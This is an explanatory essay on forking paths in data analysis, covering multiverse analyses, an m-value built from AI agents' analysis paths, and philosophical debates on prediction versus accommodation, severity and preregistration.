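The summary of a multiverse can depend heavily on which paths are included. In the college's grid, 13 of 60 results are significant, or 22 per cent. Failing an exam is arguably a different question from quitting, and without that row the figure is 13 of 40, or 33 per cent. All 13 come from the 20 analyses of quitting that exclude people who skipped questions, so the figure would be 65 per cent if there were good reasons to exclude those people and zero if there were good reasons to keep them.

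Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that options belong in the same multiverse analysis only if the choice between them is truly arbitrary, and often one is better justified than the others. Adding poor options can hide a real effect among hundreds of null results. Some options also change the question. If poorly motivated trainees quit because they stop attending classes, adjusting for attendance removes part of the effect of motivation that the college wants to measure. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, likewise advises leaving out analyses that no reasonable person would propose.

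Steegen and colleagues agree that researchers should drop inferior options when one is clearly the best. Otherwise, they would keep every plausible option, even if some seem better than others, because readers can use the grid of results to argue about which deserve more weight. Simonsohn and colleagues add that a specification curve can show when a disagreement doesn't matter. Critics of the hurricane study disputed which storms to include and how to treat property damage, but even with the original decisions on both, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant.

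This is a good defence of publishing the whole grid, but it doesn't justify relying on a single percentage taken from it. Heyman and colleagues (2025) proposed reducing the arbitrariness by asking outsiders which options are equivalent. Such judgements will often remain difficult because, as Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious*, researchers can usually defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

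### The m-value

Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate the paths. Their m-value (short for multiverse value) is the probability that an analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines different data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines different analyses. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of a path drawn at random, then:

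m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t₀) and Pr(T ≥ t₀)

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

They estimated these probabilities for the immigration question using the logged models of the agents with opposing beliefs, plus those of 20 added agents with no stated belief. The 60 agents produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. The work cost about $100 in total. One human team had reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero. That result had an m-value of 0.03, meaning about 66 of the 4,392 models gave a result at least that far below zero (2 × 66 / 4,392).

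Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results from 42 human teams. If the human results had been random draws from the agents' models, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1 per cent would have had one below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5 per cent and 1.8 per cent. Among statistically significant results, 40 per cent of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17 per cent of the agents' results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

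It is also consistent with people and agents working differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had used, and people who try a wider range of methods will get more extreme results even if nobody selects for them.

### What the m-value depends on

An m-value depends on how the agents sample paths. Suppose 4 per cent of the analyses that measure immigration as a flow reach a certain positive result, and none that measure it as a stock do. If a quarter of the agents' models use the flow, 1 per cent of all models reach that result and its m-value is 0.02. If three quarters use the flow, the m-value is 0.06, even though the data and the claim are the same.

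The instructions strongly influenced this mixture, since they listed seven kinds of choice to vary and told the agents not to settle on one method early. An agent's 100 models were also not independent draws, because the agent built on its earlier results. Every model that passed review counts equally, including those an agent tried once and would never have reported.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, their assigned beliefs and their prompts. When they rebuilt the reference set with a different agent and language model, the new m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the originals, which is reassuring. The two sets also agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the 897 human results. But they disagreed on about 63 results, which is many given that only about 121 were below 0.05 originally.

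Even a perfectly estimated m-value would not be a corrected p-value. If most analyses find a pattern that chance produced in the data, a false result will look typical. An extreme result may be correct if most analysts make the same mistake. An ordinary m-value also does not rule out that someone selected the result. The middle 95 per cent of estimates from the agents' models ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, so a researcher could have picked a significant result in either direction without getting an m-value below 0.05.

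### Tools that display an agent's path

Two tools from 2026 show people the choices an agent made, or could have made, without reducing them to one number. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) starts from the code and reports of many completed analyses. It uses a language model to extract each decision from the code, groups decisions that amount to the same option, and then groups competing options into forks. Every item links to the lines of code behind it, and a person settles the doubtful cases. The display can reveal "silent" decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report. It hides how each option would change the result, so that reviewers judge the options on their merits.

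Balaji and colleagues listed the forks from the code because a list drawn up in advance can miss important ones. They point out that Miao and colleagues let their agents vary seven kinds of choice. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decisions by their agents into fixed categories, about a third did not fit.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether seeing other analysis paths changes what people believe. They asked 48 participants for their opinion on a question, showed them analyses by an AI agent, and asked again. Participants who saw a single analysis with an extreme result tended to rely on it too heavily. Those who also saw alternatives relied on it less, and their final opinions were closer to the median of all the results, though they found the display more demanding. Showing nine paths was little better than showing three.

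The median depends on which paths are in the set, so it is not necessarily the right answer. But participants rarely suggested specific alternatives when asked what they would try next, so an agent that reports only its final analysis cannot count on readers to think of the other analyses.

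## Why should it matter whether the hypothesis came before the data?

Preregistration and held-out data are worth the trouble only if data provide weaker evidence once researchers have used them to choose a hypothesis or an analysis. Some philosophers and statisticians deny that the evidence is weaker. Suppose Penny and Annie both propose the rule that trainees who score 10 or more on eight particular questions will quit. Penny worked out the rule from earlier research, then checked it against 60 trainees. Annie looked at the same 60 trainees and built the rule to fit them. The rule is right about the same people in both cases, so it is not obvious why Penny should have better evidence for it.

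Philosophers say that Penny predicted the data and Annie accommodated them. Predictivism is the view that prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) adds the case of a scientist who secretly collects data, fits her theory to them and then announces the same results as a prediction. If timing made no difference to how strongly data support a theory, she would have lied only about an irrelevant detail, yet most people would call this a serious deception.

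Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) counts Leibniz, William Whewell and C. S. Peirce among the predictivists. Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed, writing that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should give them little weight (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

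### The case that timing is irrelevant

A rule has the same content whoever thought of it. If evidence is purely a relation between a hypothesis and some data, it doesn't matter when the hypothesis was proposed. The likelihood principle is a precise version of this view, in which data bear on hypotheses only through the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis.

Suppose someone flips a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with the third tail on the last flip. This result is 4.8 times as likely with a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time as with a fair coin. The ratio is the same whether she planned to flip 12 times or to stop at the third tail. But the one-sided p-value is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second, because it also includes the probability of more extreme results that did not occur, and those results differ between the plans.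 Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle can therefore ignore what a researcher would have done with other data, but Gelman and Loken's criticism depends on it.

Likelihood alone, however, favours hypotheses tailored to the data. The observed sequence of tosses is 4,096 times as likely if the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence as if the coin was fair, yet nobody would believe the coin was bound to produce it. Bayesians therefore also consider how probable a hypothesis was before the data were seen. Suppose the trainees' data are 50 times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. If the rule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right beforehand, the data raise this to about 5 per cent. If earlier research had already given it a 1 in 5 chance, they raise it to 93 per cent.

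In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and used this kind of reasoning to explain why prediction seems to matter. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that reason also supports the hypothesis. Penny's rule looks better because of the earlier research, and Annie could be just as confident if she read it.

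This is convincing in principle but hard to apply, because Annie has to judge, after seeing the data, how plausible her rule was beforehand. Bayesians have a related problem with "old evidence". Once someone knows the data, the data have a probability of 1, and applying Bayes' theorem literally then gives the hypothesis no extra support. Colin Howson's solution is to calculate as if the data were still unknown. A computer can do this easily, but a researcher who noticed the scores bunching above 10 may sincerely believe that 10 was always the natural cutoff.

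### When the order is itself evidence

A Bayesian can still care about when a hypothesis was proposed if the timing carries information. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a man charged with murdering a drug dealer in a park. He says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" do it, in a city where about 1 per cent of people are Pacific Islanders. A DNA report on blood from the scene contains an unknown person's profile that is much more common among Samoans than in most other populations.

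Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man who knew about the report would certainly tell this story, while one who did not know would have a 5 per cent chance of telling it. They assume an innocent man who saw a Samoan killer would tell it either way. On these figures, the story favours a Samoan killer over the defendant by 20 to 1 if the defendant did not know about the report, and favours neither if he did. The DNA is the same in both cases, but the story's value as evidence depends on what the man knew when he told it.

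Maher's best-known example is similar. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the apparently random results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another predicts the same 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Someone guessing would get all 99 right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person probably has some reliable method, and we should trust their 100th prediction.

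Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 flips alternate between heads and tails. Most people would then trust both callers about equally, because the pattern is obvious to anyone. In Maher's version, the successful calls matter because they reveal a method that nobody can see directly.

### Whether the data built the hypothesis

Data can support a hypothesis that someone built to fit them, though some philosophers have denied this. Howson showed it with an urn of black and white tickets. If someone draws a large number of tickets and 30 per cent are black, the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the urn is black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

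John Worrall's more careful version divides a theory into a core claim and details that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. According to Worrall, the bands then support this wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but do not show that light is a wave. If the theory, with its wavelength now fixed, correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports the core too.

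Annie's core claim is that poorly motivated people are more likely to quit, and the details are her eight questions and the cutoff of 10. On Worrall's view, her data indicate which questions and cutoff to use if the core claim is right, but they do not support the core claim itself. In a passage Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Worrall explains that he wants more than a good fit because people can build any core idea into a theory with the right consequences.

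In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the time order of theory and evidence affects how strongly the evidence supports the theory. In his mature view, it does not even matter whether a scientist actually used the data, only whether the theory needed them. This means we don't have to know what the scientist was thinking. A theory may also need only some of the data. If 60 points lie close to a straight line, any two of them are enough to fix a line, and the other 58 could have shown that a line was wrong.

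In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) apply a similar distinction to held-out data. They trained a model to detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital. Its AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from that hospital and 0.94 on images from another. They argue that even correct answers on unseen images are closer to accommodations than they appear, because training selected the model for patterns that the new images share.

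This is a fair warning about how far a success on held-out data extends, but the held-out score still exposes overfitting.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. If we judge evidence by severity, its strength depends on what would have happened with other data, contrary to the likelihood principle.

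Mayo uses the idea to separate harmless from harmful accommodation. Suppose a teacher averages a class's scores on a college entrance test and concludes that the average is 1,100. She built this hypothesis from the scores, so it was bound to fit them. But if the average were not 1,100, the scores would not have given that figure, so the hypothesis has passed a very severe test.

Her contrasting example is a study that compared many early childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so finding a hypothesis among them is not a severe test of it. Annie's rule has the same weakness if her search would often have found an equally accurate rule in a useless questionnaire. Shuffling the outcomes and repeating the search measures how often that would happen.

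Critics have objected that Mayo asks different questions in these examples. For the class average, she asks whether that particular hypothesis would have fitted the data if it were false, but for the childhood study, she asks whether the search would have turned up *some* hypothesis that fitted. Mayo has replied that both questions follow from a single idea of severity. The second question is usually the important one for readers of research, and they need a description of the whole search to answer it.

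### A straight line and a curve

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) explain why prediction is valuable without treating it as a special kind of evidence. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator come from their paper, although in the original version the two may propose different theories.

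Suppose a sunflower grows 10 centimetres a week, and a gardener measures it once a week for six weeks, with an error of a few centimetres. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its starting height. A fifth-degree curve, which includes powers of the week number up to the fifth, has six, so it can pass through all six points exactly.

| Week | Measured height (cm) | Straight line | Fifth-degree curve |
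|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| 4 | 43 | 40 | 43 |
| 5 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 6 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| 7 | Not yet measured (true height 70) | 69 | 140 |

The curve fits the six measurements perfectly, but it fits the measurement errors as well as the real growth, so it predicts that the sunflower will more than double in height in a week.

Now suppose Penny sees only the first four weeks and predicts the next two, while Annie sees all six. If Penny fits a straight line, she predicts 51 and 61 centimetres, close to the measured 50 and 58. If she fits a curve that passes exactly through her four points, she predicts 68 and 107. A reader who knows only that Penny's predictions were accurate can therefore infer that she probably did not overfit, but one who knows only that Annie's formula fits all six points cannot tell whether she used the line or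 the curve.

Once both researchers show their formulas, the reader no longer needs this clue. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the line loses about 2.5 points for its imperfect fit and 2 for its parameters, so it scores −4.5 (leaving out a constant shared by both models). The curve loses nothing for fit and 6 for its parameters, so it scores −6, which is worse than the line. For regression, the penalty for parameters is the same as the optimism formula, 2σ²p/n, on a different scale.

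If Penny and Annie both used a straight line, Penny's successful prediction of two of the points gives us no extra reason to trust her line. Annie's line should be slightly more accurate on average, because she fitted it to six measurements instead of four. Hitchcock and Sober also give the example of Marsha, who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She accommodated her data, and she didn't need to predict the width first.

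Their position is therefore a form of *weak* predictivism, the view that prediction is valuable as a sign of something else. *Strong* predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself. They do not say how often real research resembles the cases where prediction helps, but the earlier evidence on small samples and long lists of predictors suggests that it often does.

### What the formula leaves out

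Douglas and Magnus accept that prediction guards against overfitting, but doubt that a formula can replace it. Akaike's result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the formula, and it is often unclear what counts as a parameter in a scientific theory. They also point out that the idea applies more widely than the formula. A neural network trained to tell rocks from mines by sonar can memorise its training examples if it is too complex, and testing it on new examples will reveal this whether or not anyone can calculate an Akaike score.

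Their most important objection for forking paths is that k depends on how someone describes the model. The gardener could write five of the curve's six numbers into the formula as if they were fixed and call only the last one adjustable. The curve would still pass through every point, but k would be 1 and its score would beat the line's. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only if the reason for considering each model is independent of the current data.

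Annie's rule has the same problem. It looks simple because it is a sum of eight answers with one cutoff, but she used the data to choose both the questions and the cutoff. Choosing the best of 100 useless predictors uses nearly eight degrees of freedom, even though the final model shows only one predictor. Hitchcock and Sober's claim that prediction adds nothing therefore holds only when the reader knows the whole search, not just the published formula.

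A model can also fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this "benign" overfitting, which happens with some very large models. It is another reason to check predictions on new data instead of relying on a count of parameters.

### Rubin and the tests nobody ran

The philosophers mostly discuss theories that imply a definite result, but in Gelman and Loken's examples, the hypothesis came first and only the analysis depended on the data. In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) distinguishes p-hacking from following rules that don't depend on the result, such as "take logarithms if the scores are badly skewed".

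| Solution | Rules that ignore the result | p-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter significance threshold | Works, because the number of possible tests is known | Fails, because the number of tests is unknown |
| Preregistration | Fails if the plan contains if–then rules | Works |
| Reporting results under other choices | Fails | Works, by exposing unfavourable results |
| Giving up long-run error rates | Works | Tests the researchers actually ran still count |

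Rubin attributes the failures in the middle column to if–then rules, which lead to different tests in different samples. He calculates that three such rules, which create eight possible tests, raise the false positive rate from 5 to 33.66 per cent. A preregistered plan that contains the rules would have the same problem, and a plan without them might force researchers to analyse badly skewed data without adjusting for the skew.

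The 33.66 per cent figure is too high for rules that ignore the result. It is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant (1 − 0.95⁸), but each repetition of the study would include only one of them. If each test gives a false positive in 5 per cent of the samples for which the rule selects it, the overall rate is also 5 per cent. The rate rises only if a rule tends to select a test in samples where that test gives a false positive. Most sensible if–then rules in a preregistered plan therefore carry a much lower risk of false positives than Rubin suggests.

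Rubin's last solution is to give up the approach of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who judged a test by how often it would err over many repetitions. R. A. Fisher instead interpreted a p-value as a measure of the evidence in one sample. Rubin explains that Fisherian and Bayesian statements are conditional on the test that researchers conducted and the sample they drew. On this view, other tests they could have run do not weaken the result.

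Gelman and Loken instead judge the whole procedure, including the tests the researcher would have chosen if the data had been different. In the herbal drink example, the two approaches agree if the analyst would have tested the men whatever the data looked like. They disagree if she tests the men because the plot shows a stronger difference for them, since choosing the test that way nearly doubles her false positive rate. How surprising a low p-value is then depends on why she chose the test as well as which test she ran.

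Rubin could reply that looking at the plot amounted to testing both sexes, so both tests count. This would bring him close to Gelman and Loken in practice, but it would give up the main attraction of his view, that readers need only consider the tests a paper reports.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) point out in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that researchers can validly use the same data to choose an analysis and to draw a conclusion, provided their calculation accounts for the choice, as selective inference does. Preregistration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for valid inference.

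### Can preregistration help a weak theory?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a statistical test is informative only if its model closely reflects the theory. When that link is weak, a registered plan does little to improve it, and they see little reason to expect that writing one will lead researchers to better theories.

In the study of shirt colours, the theory did not say how the effect should depend on other conditions, so Tracy and Beall could keep the theory after a failed replication by proposing that the effect depended on the weather. Choosing the analysis before seeing the data would have made the p-value interpretable, but it would not have settled whether a failed replication counted against the theory.

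Defenders of preregistration can accept most of this. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) had already argued that preregistration does not in itself make a study better or worse. Drawing on Mayo's work, he wrote that its purpose is to let others judge how severely a study tested its prediction. A preregistered test of a vague theory may still be a poor test, but preregistration lets readers see that.

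The criticism also matters less for a predictive rule. Suppose a college wants to know who will quit. If it registers the eight questions and the cutoff, and the rule works on the next few intakes, the rule is useful even if nobody can explain it. But without an explanation, the college has less reason to expect the rule to keep working when the course or the trainees change.

### When the reader cannot see the search

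Suppose a reader finds an article that reports Annie's rule, with its accuracy of 76 per cent and its p-value of 0.0002, but does not explain how she chose the questions, the cutoff or the six people to exclude. The views lead to different advice:

| View | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| Likelihood principle with prior probabilities | Judge how plausible this exact rule was before the data, and ask whether any data are missing |
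| Worrall | Assume the data fixed every detail that the theory left open, and look for support elsewhere |
| Mayo | Treat the rule as untested until someone shows that the search would rarely have produced such a result by chance |
| Hitchcock and Sober | Suspect overfitting, and take successful predictions as a sign of its absence |
| Rubin | Accept the p-value for this test if there were no undisclosed tests of the same hypothesis |
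| Gelman and Loken | Assume the choices could have been different with other data, unless Annie fixed them in advance |

Even someone who thinks timing is irrelevant has reason to distrust the article. The likelihood principle applies to all the data, and Annie left out six people her rule misclassified. Just as a jury has to consider how likely the defendant was to tell his story, the reader has to consider how likely Annie was to *report* these 54 people and this rule, which depends on how she selected them.

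The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about cases where all the relevant information is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even some opponents of predictivism accept that a successful prediction can tell us something useful about a theory. Douglas and Magnus add that real scientists never have complete information, so they cannot replace this clue by inspecting the theory directly.

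Prediction also has a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodated data are less open to suspicion of manipulation than predicted data. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it, and can use flexible exclusions and coding to do so. A prediction is much more convincing if the researcher also fixed the analysis in advance or if somebody else collected the data.

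The reader also needs to know how many people made predictions. Douglas and Magnus cite Eric Barnes's point that correctly calling a series of coin flips is less impressive if many people have been trying.
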